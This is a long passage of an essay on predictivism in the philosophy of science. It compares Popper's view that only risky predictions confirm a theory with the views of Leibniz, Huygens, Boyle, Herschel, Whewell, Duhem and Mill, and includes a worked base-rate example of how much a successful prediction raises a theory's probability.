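# Popper on novel predictions as evidence, compared with Leibniz, Herschel, Whewell and Peirce

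## Prediction, accommodation and the question in dispute

Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a scientific theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theorist already knew the fact and built the theory to fit it. Scientists and philosophers have argued over versions of this view since the seventeenth century. Leibniz, Christiaan Huygens, John Herschel, William Whewell and Charles Sanders Peirce all praised hypotheses that predict new facts, though most of them also counted known facts as evidence. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought the preference for prediction was a mistake. In the twentieth century, the philosopher Karl Popper defended an extreme version, holding that a theory's successes count only when they come from risky predictions that could have refuted it.

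In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes illustrates the intuition behind predictivism by asking the reader to imagine inheriting a small fortune and interviewing two financial advisers. Each has a theory of what moves investment prices, and each can explain in detail why prices rose and fell over the past five years. One adviser proposed his theory before the five years began, and prices then did what he had forecast. The other developed hers after the prices were on record. Many people would hire the forecaster without hesitation, and the question is whether they would have a good reason to.

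In ordinary speech, to predict is to say what will happen, but philosophers in this debate now mostly define prediction by what the theorist used in constructing the theory. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the usual definitions. A hypothesis that fits some data predicts them if nobody designed it to fit them, and accommodates them if its author did. On these definitions a theory can predict something that everyone already knew, provided the fact played no part in the theory's construction. Older writers tended to go by date, and counted as predictions only consequences that nobody knew when the theory appeared. These rival definitions of a "novel" fact classify some famous cases differently, but they give the same result for the two advisers. The word "fits" is deliberately loose, because a statistical hypothesis seldom entails any particular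 result. For example, the hypothesis that a coin is fair makes ten heads in a row improbable but does not rule it out.

Evidence confirms a theory when it makes the theory more credible. Those who measure credibility by probability write this as P(T | E) > P(T), meaning that theory T is more probable given evidence E than without it. Confirmation in this sense comes in degrees, and a well-confirmed theory can still be false.

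### Why agreement with known facts was too easy

The dispute grew out of an older quarrel about how far science may go beyond what anyone can observe. In the method of hypothesis, one proposes an unobserved cause and judges it by whether its consequences agree with observation. Isaac Newton rejected hypotheses in his *Principia* of 1687, and many eighteenth-century writers followed him in accepting only theories that one could deduce from the phenomena. Others defended the method. Barnes gives the example of David Hartley, whose *Observations on Man* of 1749 proposed that a subtle fluid, an aether, in the brain and nerves carried vibrations from one part of the perceptual system to another. Hartley used this fluid to explain sleep, memory, taste, paralysis, sexual desire and the formation of ideas. He argued that he did not need direct evidence that the fluid existed, because a supposition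 gains indirect evidence by explaining a great variety of phenomena.

His critics replied that success of this sort was too easy to achieve. Descartes's physics, Galen's physiology and Ptolemy's astronomy could all agree with every known phenomenon if their defenders made suitable adjustments. Barnes illustrates this with a simple example. Someone holds that all bread is nourishing, but bread from one region of France turns out to be poisonous. The defender then amends the hypothesis to exclude bread from that region. The amended hypothesis agrees with everything anyone has observed, and the defender could amend it again for any later exception.

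Some chemists seriously proposed something similar. According to one eighteenth-century theory, burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. When it became clear that some bodies gain weight as they burn, a few supporters of the theory suggested that phlogiston has negative weight, so that losing it makes a body heavier. This accounted for the weight gain, but even some who believed in phlogiston found it unconvincing.

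Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, point out that for almost any set of data points, some polynomial, perhaps a very complicated one, passes exactly through all of them. No scientist takes that exact fit as a sign that the curve is correct. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, make the general point that nobody should be surprised if a theory agrees with the observations used to construct it. It would agree with them whether it was a good theory or a heavily patched bad one.

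The method of hypothesis therefore needed a safeguard, and prediction looked like the right one because nobody can adjust a hypothesis to fit an observation that has not yet been made. In the nineteenth century, Herschel and Whewell argued that a hypothesis about unobservable causes becomes legitimate when it leads to the discovery of previously unknown phenomena. Hartley's fluid fails this test.

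Accommodation is often respectable, although the bread and phlogiston examples make it look otherwise. Douglas and Magnus repeat an example that Hitchcock and Sober devised. Marsha lays a tape measure along her desk, sees that the far edge falls almost exactly at the 150 mark, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She formed the hypothesis to fit the measurement, and the measurement is excellent evidence for it. So the fault in the amended hypothesis about bread can't simply be that its author had the facts first.

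### Three positions

Philosophers have taken three main views of how much the history of a fact and a theory matters.

Some hold that evidence supports a theory equally well whether it was found before or after the theory was proposed, so the dates matter only to historians. Douglas and Magnus call this view accommodationism. Mill and Keynes are its classic representatives.

Predictivists hold that accommodated facts count, and that predicted facts count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) contains a compact formula for this. Let O stand for the statement that the theorist used evidence E in constructing theory T. Predictivism then amounts to

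P(T | E and not-O) > P(T | E and O).

Leibniz, Whewell and most present-day predictivists hold that a theory is more probable, given the evidence, if its author did not use that evidence to make it.

The third position, the exclusive thesis, is that only successful predictions support a theory and that accommodated facts give it no support. Popper made falsifiability, a theory's openness to refutation by some possible observation, the mark of science (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). He is linked with the exclusive thesis by his rule, in *Science* (Popper 1957), that confirmations "should count only if they are the result of risky predictions". But he held that such successes give a theory only "corroboration", a record of severe tests survived, and he denied that corroboration makes the theory probable.

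Douglas and Magnus tell a story that helps readers see which side they favor. One scientist draws a prediction from her theory, tests it and succeeds. Another collects evidence and alters her theory to fit it. A third gathers evidence in secret, alters her theory to fit it, and then announces the result she already has as a prediction. She repeats the experiment and gets the same result. She has plainly deceived people. A predictivist can say that the lie gained her credit for the extra support a real prediction provides. An accommodationist has to say that she lied about something with no bearing on how well her evidence supports her theory. Many readers will find that hard to accept, though their discomfort may only reflect a dislike of liars.

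The exclusive thesis faces a stronger objection than predictivism does. Dellsén, who calls it naive predictivism, imagines a hypothesis that has correctly predicted many results. Its author then modifies it to fit one more result while keeping its agreement with the earlier ones. Because the author designed the new version to fit every result, the exclusive thesis implies that none of them support it, while the old version keeps all its support despite failing to fit the latest result. This ranks the two versions in the wrong order, since scientists constantly revise hypotheses in this way and usually improve them. A defender might answer that the new version inherits support from the old, but would then have to explain how support passes from one hypothesis to another, which the thesis itself does not do. According to Douglas and Magnus, predictivists have largely conceded since the late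 1980s that accommodated evidence gives a theory some support, and the current dispute is between accommodationists and those who think prediction gives more.

### The puzzle

Both sides of the predictivist's inequality contain the same theory T and the same evidence E, and they differ only in O, a fact about what a theorist did. If the theory and the evidence are the same, how can it matter which came first?

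Barnes isolates the problem with an example from the philosopher Colin Howson. In one version, someone plots data points and then draws the smoothest curve through them, which turns out to be bizarrely irregular. In the other, someone draws the same curve on blank paper, and the data that come in later fall neatly on it. We are strongly inclined to say that the curve is much better supported in the second version, even though the curve and the points are the same in both.

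Many everyday examples blur the question because they compare theories that differ in content. In *Prediction vs Explanation*, Friedman describes a theorist who does ten experiments, frames a theory and correctly predicts the outcome of ten more, while a rival waits for all twenty results and then frames a theory consistent with them. The two theories disagree about the twenty-first experiment, and Friedman asks which theorist is more likely to be right. But one theory may be better than the other in ways that a careful reader could see without knowing when either was proposed. Howson's curve example avoids this difference in content.

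The case against giving weight to the order is serious. Barnes observes that predictivism makes the probability of a theory depend on what the person who constructed it knew and meant to do. He calls this commitment "biographicalism", and it has drawn passionate rejections. Scientists who assess a theory seldom know such things, because research papers rarely record them. Historians sometimes recover the information from archives, but often years after the rivalry between the theories has ended. Scientists do not seem to miss this information, since they mostly ignore the biography of a theory's author except in disputes over who discovered something first, and it would be odd if they had been leaving out a whole category of evidence.

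Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, points out that favouring prediction also conflicts with the principle that one should use all the evidence one has. If a fact supports a theory better when the theorist didn't take it into account, theorists seem to do better by not knowing things. For example, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation, predicted that starlight bends as it passes the sun. Syrjänen asks whether we should have less confidence in the theory today if astronomers had measured the bending earlier and Einstein had used their figures to build it. It's hard to say yes, since the theory and the measurements would be exactly the same.

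Historical cases are of limited help in settling whether predictivism is true, because predictivism compares prediction with accommodation, and in any actual episode a given fact was either predicted or accommodated. Barnes notes that to learn whether prediction would have made a difference in the phlogiston case, we would have to imagine a phlogiston theory that predicted the gain in weight, but there are many ways to imagine one and no obvious way to choose among them. Philosophers in this field therefore rely heavily on invented curves and invented advisers.

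### A merit in itself, or a sign of one

Much of the puzzle depends on an ambiguity in the claim that prediction counts for more. Strong predictivism is the view that prediction is better in itself, so a theory gains extra support from having predicted a fact even when everything else about the theory and the evidence is equal and known. Weak predictivism is the view that prediction is a sign of some other merit that raises a theory's credibility. Candidates for that merit include a more reliable way of arriving at theories and greater explanatory power.

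The objections from biography count mainly against strong predictivism. Dellsén remarks that on the standard accounts of what justifies a belief, whether they appeal to perception or to coherence among beliefs, how somebody came to think of a hypothesis plays no part. Anyone who wants to give its origin weight of its own has to explain why, and he has found no such explanation persuasive so far. No such explanation is needed if the origin is treated only as a sign of something else, because it can be sensible to consider a theorist's working habits when they indicate something about the theory that we cannot see by examining it.

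In the example of the advisers, the client cannot judge theories of the market, and the forecaster's record is evidence that he understands it. If the client were an expert who had checked both theories line by line and found them equally sound, the dates would matter much less, and on the weak view they might not matter at all. We can therefore tell the two versions apart by asking whether prediction still adds anything once the person judging the theories has all the other relevant information. Douglas and Magnus grant that the advantage of prediction shrinks under those conditions, but reply that working scientists are never in them. Theories are rarely fully worked out, and nobody sees all their consequences, so prediction may remain a useful sign indefinitely.

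Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own, because it is evidence that the data are honest. A scientist can fake results to support a hypothesis only if they already have the hypothesis. If they designed it later to fit existing data, that motive for fraud was absent. Climate scientists, for instance, adjust their models to fit existing records, so a sceptic could not reasonably accuse them of having invented those records to suit the models. The argument is compatible with weak predictivism, since someone can worry about both faked data and patched theories. Which worry should weigh more depends on the case, particularly on how much the person judging already knows about the data and the theory.

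## Leibniz, Boyle and Huygens: prediction as an added merit

Natural philosophers praised hypotheses that predict new facts long before Herschel and Whewell did. One of the clearest early statements is in a letter that Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz sent to Hermann Conring on 19 March 1678. Conring was an Aristotelian who wanted a science of nature to start from principles known in advance to be true. Duchesneau (1982) recounts in *Leibniz et les hypothèses de physique* that Conring had objected three weeks earlier that people can invent false assumptions and still prove true things from them, so the truth of the conclusions does not establish the assumptions. His logic is sound, since the false premises "all fish are mammals" and "whales are fish" validly imply the true conclusion that whales are mammals.

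Leibniz had already granted part of this in January. He told Conring that when we can imagine several ways of producing the same effect, we should look for new experiments that exclude some of them. Without such experiments, we must make do with a possible cause, which is more probable the simpler and neater it is. His examples were Copernicus's astronomy and parts of Descartes's physics. In the March letter he said more about what makes a possible cause credible, making three claims that are easy to confuse.

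### The letter to Conring

Leibniz began with the claim that a hypothesis is more probable the simpler it is to understand and the more phenomena it explains from fewer assumptions. This claim doesn't depend on prediction, since one can compare two hypotheses this way even when every relevant fact is already known. It also counts against some of the patched theories that made the method of hypothesis look too easy. The amended hypothesis about nourishing bread does badly by this standard, because each exception adds an assumption but explains only one more fact.

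Leibniz's reason for thinking that simplicity makes a hypothesis more probable was partly theological. *Teleology and Realism in Leibniz's Philosophy of Science* (2019) quotes his *Discourse on Metaphysics*, in which he compared God's independent decrees to expenditures that a wise creator keeps down. Readers who do not share his theology need another reason to favor simpler hypotheses.

Leibniz next claimed that we may accept a hypothesis as "physically certain" if it satisfies all the phenomena that occur, as the right key does with a cipher. Whether this requires prediction depends on what he meant by "all the phenomena that occur". If he meant everything observed so far, the hypothesis need only fit known facts. If he also meant phenomena observed later, it must fit facts that its author did not have. The comparison with a cipher does not settle which he meant, because a decoder usually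 already has the whole message.

Only the last claim is plainly about prediction. Leibniz held that the hypotheses that deserve the highest praise, "next to truth", are those that let us make predictions even about phenomena or experiments that nobody has yet tried, because in practice we can use such a hypothesis in place of the truth. Someone who has to act in an untried situation needs to know what will happen there, and a hypothesis that reliably predicts this is nearly as good as a true one, even if it is false.

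Leibniz did not say in this passage, as a predictivist needs him to, that a predicted fact raises a hypothesis's probability more than a known fact does. Fatollahi (2026), in *The Method of Hypotheses in Early Modern Natural Philosophy*, reads him as holding that simple hypotheses become physically certain when they explain a great deal and also predict new things. But in the letter Leibniz ties physical certainty to agreement with the phenomena and adds prediction afterwards, as a further merit. A predictivist can reply that it is sensible to rely on a hypothesis in untried cases only if success in such cases is strong evidence for it. Leibniz may well have thought so. He told the French philosopher Simon Foucher that experience assures us of only two things: that our appearances are connected in a way that lets us predict future ones successfully, and that this connection must have a constant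 cause.

### Why a key that decodes a long letter is probably right

Descartes compared a hypothesis to the key to a code before Leibniz did. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he explained magnetism, fire and much else by the sizes, shapes and motions of particles too small to see, and he had to say how he could know about them. He imagined someone trying to read a coded letter in Latin, who replaces each character with the next one in the alphabet and finds that the message makes good sense. The writer might have used another code and meant something else, but Descartes thought this hardly credible, especially if the letter is long. He called such assurance "moral certainty", or certainty firm enough for everyday purposes. People who have never been to Rome are certain in this way that it is a town in Italy.

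The longer a coded message is, the less likely a wrong solution is to fit it by luck. A Latin alphabet of 23 letters allows only 22 ways of shifting every letter by the same number of places. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a wrong shift has one chance in fifty of turning any given word into a real Latin word. If the message is one word long, the expected number of wrong shifts that work by luck is 22/50, or 0.44, so finding a shift that works is weak evidence that it is the right one. For two words the expected number is 22/2,500, which is less than one in a hundred, and for ten words it is negligible.

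If the key can instead replace each letter with any other, in no regular order, there are about 2.6 × 10²² possible keys. On the same assumption about luck, we should expect about two wrong keys to make sense of a thirteen-word letter. A decoder's success therefore depends both on how much text the key makes sense of and on how many keys the decoder was free to try. This is why it mattered to Descartes that he had derived so much from "just a few principles", and why Leibniz counted assumptions.

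This calculation does not depend on when the decoder read the words. Prediction becomes useful when two keys fit the text in hand equally well. Leibniz remarked that if two people each claim to have found the key to a letter, it is hard to show that one key is better without applying them. Fatollahi takes him to mean that one should try both keys on further letters, where a wrong key will soon produce nonsense. Those letters could be centuries old, provided neither decoder used them to find the key. Prediction in this looser sense means a consequence that nobody used in framing the hypothesis, whereas the predictions in the letter to Conring concern experiments that nobody has yet made. Descartes also had the looser sense in mind when he wrote that we can tell we have found the right causes once they explain phenomena we were not thinking of at the start.

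Both men saw that the comparison has limits. Descartes admitted that a craftsman could make two clocks that look alike from the outside but have quite different mechanisms, and that God could likewise have produced everything we see in many ways. Leibniz noted that someone could deliberately write a letter that makes sense under several keys. A further difficulty is that a decoder knows there is a message and can recognise Latin, whereas in physics it is less clear when an explanation has succeeded, and a theorist may judge his own too generously.

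Leibniz admired the ingenuity of Descartes's physics but complained that it rested on a few commonplace experiences that other systems could explain equally well. He also objected that Descartes's theory of the magnet did not explain declination, the amount by which a compass needle departs from true north. Descartes had claimed at least moral certainty for his explanations, but nobody now believes in the grooved particles by which he explained magnetism.

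### Huygens and the cut crystal

The Dutch physicist and astronomer Christiaan Huygens used the same comparison. He wrote in a letter of 1676 that the only demonstrations in physics are like those in deciphering, where one starts from slight conjectures and becomes very certain as the words fall into place. He set out his view most fully in the preface to *Treatise on Light* (1690), his work on the wave theory of light. He explained there that geometers prove their propositions from incontestable principles, while in physics the conclusions have to verify the principles. Such verification can give a probability scarcely short of complete proof when the consequences agree perfectly with the phenomena observed in experiments, especially if these are numerous, "and further, principally, when one can imagine and foresee new phenomena" and the facts turn out as expected.

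Huygens was writing about probability, and he clearly counted known phenomena as evidence, with more of them giving more support. But he valued the prediction of new phenomena above agreement with known ones. This makes him a clearer predictivist than Leibniz, and it counts against Popper's belief that the demand for new predictions was a recent idea.

The body of the book describes a case in which Huygens had both kinds of evidence for one theory. Iceland crystal, a transparent form of calcite, splits a ray of light into two, only one of which follows the ordinary law of refraction. Huygens supposed that the waves responsible for the irregular ray spread through the crystal as spheroids, or flattened spheres. He worked out in detail how light should behave on passing through the crystal's natural faces and found that his observations agreed. He called this "no slight proof" of his suppositions.

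Huygens then worked out what should happen if the crystal were cut along planes where it does not naturally split. Any surface inclined to the crystal's axis at 45 degrees 20 minutes should refract light exactly as a natural face does. A surface cut at right angles to the axis should let a ray that strikes it squarely pass straight through. After many trials he found a way to polish the cut surfaces. They behaved as he had predicted, and he wrote that this confirmed his suppositions "marvellously".

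A predictivist would expect the difference between Huygens's two verdicts, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction. The new cuts also tested the spheroids at angles that the natural faces could not provide, so they would have added to the evidence even if somebody had made the measurements before he predicted the results.

Huygens kept his suppositions despite an observation he admitted he could not explain. After finishing his account, he discovered that a ray already split by one crystal may or may not split again in a second, depending on how the second is turned. He wrote that further suppositions seemed necessary, but that those he had already made would keep their probability after passing so many tests.

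### Boyle's marks of an excellent hypothesis

Robert Boyle, the leading English experimenter of the generation before Newton, listed the qualities of a good hypothesis and of an excellent one in a manuscript note. A good hypothesis must be intelligible, avoid absurdities, and explain the relevant phenomena or at least be compatible with them. An excellent one must also have some grounds beyond its agreement with the phenomena, be the simplest of the good ones, and either be the only one that explains the phenomena or explain them better than any other. It should also allow a skilled naturalist to foretell future phenomena, above all the results of experiments "aptly devised" to examine it. Boyle specified that these results might agree or disagree with the hypothesis, so it could fail the test.

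For Boyle, prediction is thus one of four marks of an excellent hypothesis, and a hypothesis can be good without it. He also warned natural philosophers against building theories to explain all the phenomena of nature before they had noticed a tenth of them. A careful theorist who follows this advice will have accommodated many facts before predicting any, and this accommodation is a sign of diligence.

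Boyle's own practice agrees with his lists. He held that natural phenomena arise from the size, shape and motion of small pieces of matter. In *The Grounds for and Excellence of the Corpuscular or Mechanical Philosophy* (1674), he defended this view mainly by arguing that its principles were clearer, simpler and more comprehensive than those of the Aristotelians and the chemists. He relied largely on facts that all parties already knew.

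Fatollahi argues that comparison of this kind was the real method of hypothesis in the seventeenth century. Historians have often credited Descartes, Huygens and Leibniz with the simpler view that a hypothesis gains support whenever its consequences prove true. According to Fatollahi, these three thought a hypothesis credible because it was better than every available rival, and ideally because it was the only plausible one. This answers Conring's objection as far as anything can, since the possibility that false assumptions have true consequences matters less if nobody can find a plausible alternative. The reading fits Boyle very well. It fits Huygens's preface less well because the preface mentions no rivals, so Fatollahi has to draw on Huygens's letters and his writing about gravity.

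### Newton's refusal

Isaac Newton would not admit a hypothesis on any of these grounds. In his first letter on colours, in 1672, he wrote that his theory was not a hypothesis and that his experiments established it directly. He said he had not arrived at it by inferring "'tis thus because not otherwise" or because it satisfied all the phenomena. He took the same position in 1713, in the General Scholium added to the second edition of the *Principia*, where he wrote that he did not "feign" hypotheses about the cause of gravity. He held that in experimental philosophy one must deduce propositions from the phenomena and then generalise them by induction.

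Newton proved, for example, that a body sweeps out equal areas in equal times if, and only if, the force on it points towards a fixed centre. Anyone who finds that a planet sweeps out equal areas can therefore deduce that the force on it points to the centre, without first guessing at the force and checking the guess. Newton's rule excluded any hypothesis that lacked such a deduction, whether it predicted new facts or merely fitted old ones. He did allow hypotheses as questions that might suggest experiments.

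Newton refused to assert a hypothesis he could not prove, but he was willing to call one probable. In a draft for the *Opticks*, written in the 1690s, he proposed that particles attract and repel one another at short distances. He listed some two dozen kinds of phenomena, among them chemical solutions, the cohesion of bodies and the elasticity of air, that followed easily from this and seemed otherwise inexplicable. "The truth of this Hypothesis I assert not, because I cannot prove it," he wrote, though he thought it "very probable". He later published the idea as a query. Huygens, who also stopped short of certainty, might have assigned much the same probability to an equally successful hypothesis and accepted it.

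Newton had good reason to distrust the argument that no other explanation is available. Huygens believed that all physical causes must be mechanical, and that without this assumption we would have to give up hope of understanding anything in physics. He explained gravity by the motion of an imperceptible subtle matter, which does not exist, and wrote that if this hypothesis was false, there was little hope of finding the true one within sound philosophy. Both he and Leibniz judged universal gravitation implausible because it lacked a mechanical cause, and so rejected the better theory.

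## Herschel and Whewell: success that chance cannot explain

By 1830, work on light had made Newton's ban on hypotheses hard to keep. Thomas Young in England and Augustin Fresnel in France had revived Huygens's wave theory, and physicists could use it to calculate the results of many optical experiments. But the waves needed something to travel through, so supporters supposed that an elastic ether filled all space. Nobody had detected this ether. Anyone who accepted it had to explain why it deserved more belief than the fluid Hartley had imagined in the nerves.

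### Herschel's unexpected verifications

In his *Preliminary Discourse on the Study of Natural Philosophy* (1830), the astronomer John Herschel held that we cannot rely on a law beyond the cases from which we inferred it until we have used it to predict what will happen in other cases before we try them. He wanted investigators to act like the law's opponents, search hard for exceptions, and value the law in proportion to the severity of the trials it survives. Galileo, for example, concluded that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, but he could not test this on very light objects because the air slowed them too much. After the invention of the air pump, experimenters dropped a guinea and a feather together inside a tall glass emptied of air, and both struck the bottom at the same moment.

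Herschel ranked planned trials like this one below verifications that "spring up, as it were, spontaneously" where one would least expect them, even among cases that at first seemed hostile to the law. He wrote that such verifications were the surest mark of a well-founded law, and he called them irresistible evidence. In his example, the chemist Eilhard Mitscherlich had announced that chemically similar compounds crystallise in the same shapes. The phosphate and the arsenate of soda seemed to be similar compounds, but their crystals differed. A British chemist named Clarke then found that the two salts contained different proportions of water, so the law did not require their crystals to match. The difference in water could have been a convenient excuse, but Clarke went on to make a phosphate with the same proportion of water as the arsenate, and its crystals had exactly the arsenate's form.

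Herschel's other example concerned the speed of sound. Mathematicians had calculated it from the mechanical properties of air, but got a figure about 15 per cent too low. Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested that each vibration heats the air it compresses, and when he allowed for this heat, the calculation agreed with the measurements. Herschel took the agreement as a striking confirmation of the law that compression heats a gas, although people had measured the speed of sound long before. He was impressed that support for a law about heat came from a study of sound. His best evidence therefore has to be surprising and come from outside the work that produced the law, but it can be a result that people already knew.

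Herschel knew that surprise can mislead, and remarked that when a process first tried in a watch-glass also works on tons of material in a factory, the change of scale often impresses people more than it should. He also would not rest a theory on one striking number. Newton's theory of sound gave nearly the same speed as the correct theory, but the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange showed that it had an essential flaw. Herschel wanted theories compared with a great many observations, deliberately chosen to include extreme cases. Once a theory passes that test, he wrote, "it matters little how it has been originally framed". A strong predictivist must disagree, because strong predictivists hold that a theory's origin affects its support however thoroughly people have tested it.

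### Whewell's consilience of inductions

William Whewell wrote a history of the sciences before he wrote about their methods. He set out his tests for hypotheses in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History* (new edition, 1847) and repeated them almost word for word in *Novum Organon Renovatum* (1858).

Whewell wrote that our hypotheses "ought to foretel phenomena which have not yet been observed". To accept a hypothesis is to hold that it is true of every case it covers, past or future. A hypothesis that agrees with every known case but fails in the next one is therefore false. This explains why a failed prediction matters, but not why a successful one should count for more than agreement with known facts.

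Whewell compared finding order in recorded facts to reading what nature has written, which usually shows that we know the alphabet. He compared making a prediction to composing a sentence in nature's language and getting a plain reply. When untested facts turn out as a theorist said they would, he argued, the agreement "cannot be the work of chance", and the theory must contain a large portion of truth.

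He had good reason to say "a large portion", because he knew that false theories had also predicted correctly. Ancient astronomers explained the planets' motions with epicycles, small circles whose centres moved along larger ones, and used them to predict eclipses and the planets' positions. Newton supposed that particles of light alternate between "fits" in which they pass easily through a surface and fits in which they easily bounce off it, and could then calculate the colours of thin transparent plates. Chemists who believed in phlogiston foresaw the results of many combinations before anyone had tried them.

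Whewell drew a stronger conclusion when a hypothesis explained facts of a different kind from those its author had framed it to explain. He called this the "consilience of inductions", because conclusions from separate classes of facts had "jumped together". One of his main examples was the theory of universal gravitation, which Newton had inferred from the way the sun, moon and planets disturb one another's motions. The same force explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the earth's axis caused by the sun and moon pulling on the earth's equatorial bulge.

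The wave theory supplied more examples. Young calculated the length of a light wave from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and the result closely matched the length he had already calculated from the colours of thin plates. Huygens could not explain how a split ray behaves in a second crystal. Later physicists attributed this behaviour to polarisation, a difference between the sides of a ray. When Fresnel modified Huygens's spheroidal waves to give the correct directions for both rays in Iceland crystal, the theory also turned out to give the correct planes of polarisation.

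Consilience can involve facts that are already known, such as precession, which Greek astronomers had discovered some eighteen centuries before Newton explained it. Whewell required only that the theorist was not thinking of those facts when forming the hypothesis, and that the hypothesis explained them "of itself and without adjustment". This is close to the looser sense of prediction that Descartes had in mind.

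Whewell compared this with the way a false theory grows. The particle theory of light originally explained reflection and refraction. Its supporters then added "fits" for the colours of thin plates, complicated attractions and repulsions for the fringes of shadows, "sides" for polarisation, and special forces within crystals for double refraction. In a true theory, he thought, the original assumptions already contain most of what the next class of facts requires, so consilience and growing simplicity nearly always occur together. Leibniz's rule of explaining more from fewer assumptions would favour the same theories.

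Whewell thought consilience made us certain that a theory was true. He knew of no false hypothesis that had achieved it, and wrote that this mark of truth "has never yet been produced in favour of falsehood".

### The argument and Duhem's version of it

His argument for certainty has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A theory agrees with facts that its author did not frame it to fit.
2. The agreement is not due to chance.
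3. If the agreement is not due to chance, only the truth of the theory can explain it.
4. The theory is therefore true.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave a more cautious version in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He thought a physical theory is a system of mathematical propositions that summarises and classifies experimental laws, and that it should not try to explain phenomena by hidden causes. Some classifications are artificial, such as the alphabetical order of books in a library, but others seem natural, as when zoologists group animals by their anatomy and suspect that the groups correspond to real kinship.

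Duhem argued that a theory that was a purely artificial arrangement of known laws could yield a correct law nobody had yet observed only by extraordinary luck. One of his examples was the bright spot that Fresnel's theory implied at the centre of a round object's shadow. Duhem held that we take such a success as a sign that the theory is becoming a natural classification, in which the order of the propositions reflects a real order among things. He thought that physics could not prove this, but that physicists could not help believing it.

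Duhem thus agreed with Whewell about chance but drew a weaker conclusion. He took the wave theory's success as evidence that it had related the laws of optics to one another correctly, and physicists could keep that judgement after they gave up the ether.

### Mill's objection

John Stuart Mill attacked the use of prediction as proof in *A System of Logic* (1843). He wrote in the first edition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that fulfilled predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers gave them much weight. In a later edition he changed "the ignorant vulgar" to "the uninformed".

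Mill agreed that the success of the wave theory was not an accident. He thought some of the laws of light must be the same as some of the laws governing vibrations in an elastic fluid. But if the two agree in enough respects to account for the known phenomena, it is not strange that they agree in one more, and even twenty such agreements would not prove that the fluid exists. Gravity and the brightness of a lamp both weaken with the square of the distance, yet we do not conclude that the same mechanism produces them. Mill therefore denied that a theory's success must be due either to its truth or to chance. He added that probably a thousand other hypotheses would account for the phenomena equally well, but that we cannot conceive them because nothing in our experience resembles them.

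Mill wanted independent evidence that a supposed cause exists. Encke's comet kept returning slightly earlier than astronomers calculated, and some suspected that a thin medium in space was resisting its motion. Mill wrote that if other heavenly bodies showed the same effect, the case for the ether would be considerably stronger. Astronomers now attribute the comet's early returns mainly to gas escaping from it. But the evidence Mill hoped for would have come from a class of facts far removed from optics, so it would also have been a consilience in Whewell's sense.

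Whewell replied to Mill in 1849 by comparing science to reading an inscription. Suppose someone copies a long inscription whose last half-dozen letters are covered, and guesses those letters correctly. Whewell argued that he must have understood the inscription, and that it would be absurd to dismiss his guess because he had already copied all the letters he could see. Mill answered in a later edition that anyone whose reading makes sense of most of a long inscription already has strong evidence for it, so the last few letters add little. He also argued that a wrong reading that fitted all the visible letters would probably fit the rest too, as it would if the writer had deliberately given the inscription two meanings.

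Whewell and Mill were imagining different people. Whewell's copyist can reproduce the visible letters without understanding them, just as a theorist can reproduce known facts by adjusting a theory to fit them. Mill's reader already has an interpretation that makes sense. If we can't tell which of them we are dealing with, a correct guess at the covered letters is valuable evidence, because only someone with an interpretation is likely to make it. If we can already see that the interpretation is simple and coherent, Mill is right that a few more letters add little. The client who cannot judge his financial advisers' theories is roughly in the first position, and the expert who has checked them is in the second.

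Mill also found an inconsistency in Whewell's argument. Whewell said he knew of no case in which two conflicting hypotheses had fitted numerous and complicated phenomena equally well. But he had also said that defenders of discarded theories could nearly always have modified them to fit the facts, as Descartes's followers did with the theory that vortices of matter carry the planets round. Whewell could reply that theories modified in this way do not achieve consilience, but he would then be giving up the suggestion that agreement with numerous and complicated facts is enough.

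Mill was right to doubt the ether. Physicists abandoned the elastic ether in the early twentieth century but kept much of the mathematics of waves. This outcome fits Mill's remark that light obeys laws "partially identical" with those of an elastic fluid better than it fits Whewell's certainty.

### How often chance should produce a success

Whewell thought that a false theory was very unlikely to succeed by luck, and concluded that a successful theory was very unlikely to be false. This does not follow, because the probability that a successful theory is false also depends on the base rate, the proportion of candidate theories that are true.

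Suppose that scientists propose 10,000 theories, of which 1 in 100 is true. The true ones always pass a certain test, while each false one has a 1 in 100 chance of passing it by luck. All 100 true theories pass, and so do about 99 of the 9,900 false ones. About 199 theories pass in total, so the probability that a successful theory is true is 100/199, or about 50%. The success is strong evidence, since it raises the probability from 1% to 50%, but it is far from proof. The same calculation with other base rates gives very different answers:

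| Proportion of candidate theories that are true | Probability of truth after one success | Probability after two independent successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |

The last column shows why Whewell valued consilience so highly. A false theory that passes one test by luck is unlikely to pass a second if the tests are independent. But Mill objected that they often aren't. If a false theory passed the first test because some of its laws match the real ones, it may well pass a second for the same reason. If such a theory has an even chance of passing the second test, about 50 of the 99 lucky theories will pass it too. Where 1 theory in 100 is true, the second success then raises a theory's probability only from 50% to about 67%. Tests on facts of different kinds are more likely to be independent, which is a better reason for wanting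 variety than the surprise it causes.

The calculation depends on how likely a false theory is to agree with the facts, not on when anyone observed them. If theorists adjust every candidate until it agrees, all the false theories pass along with the true ones, and passing leaves the probability that a candidate is true at 1%.

### False theories that predicted well

Whewell could dismiss the success of epicycles because it mostly concerned the kind of facts astronomers had devised them to explain. The theory did much worse with other facts. Whewell noted that if the ancients had been able to measure the apparent sizes of the sun, moon and planets accurately, the theory would not have explained how those sizes change. In Ptolemy's version, the moon's distance varies so much that the moon should sometimes look nearly twice as wide as at other times, which it never does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia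 of Philosophy reports that some philosophers now credit Ptolemaic astronomy, along with other false theories, with impressive novel predictions.

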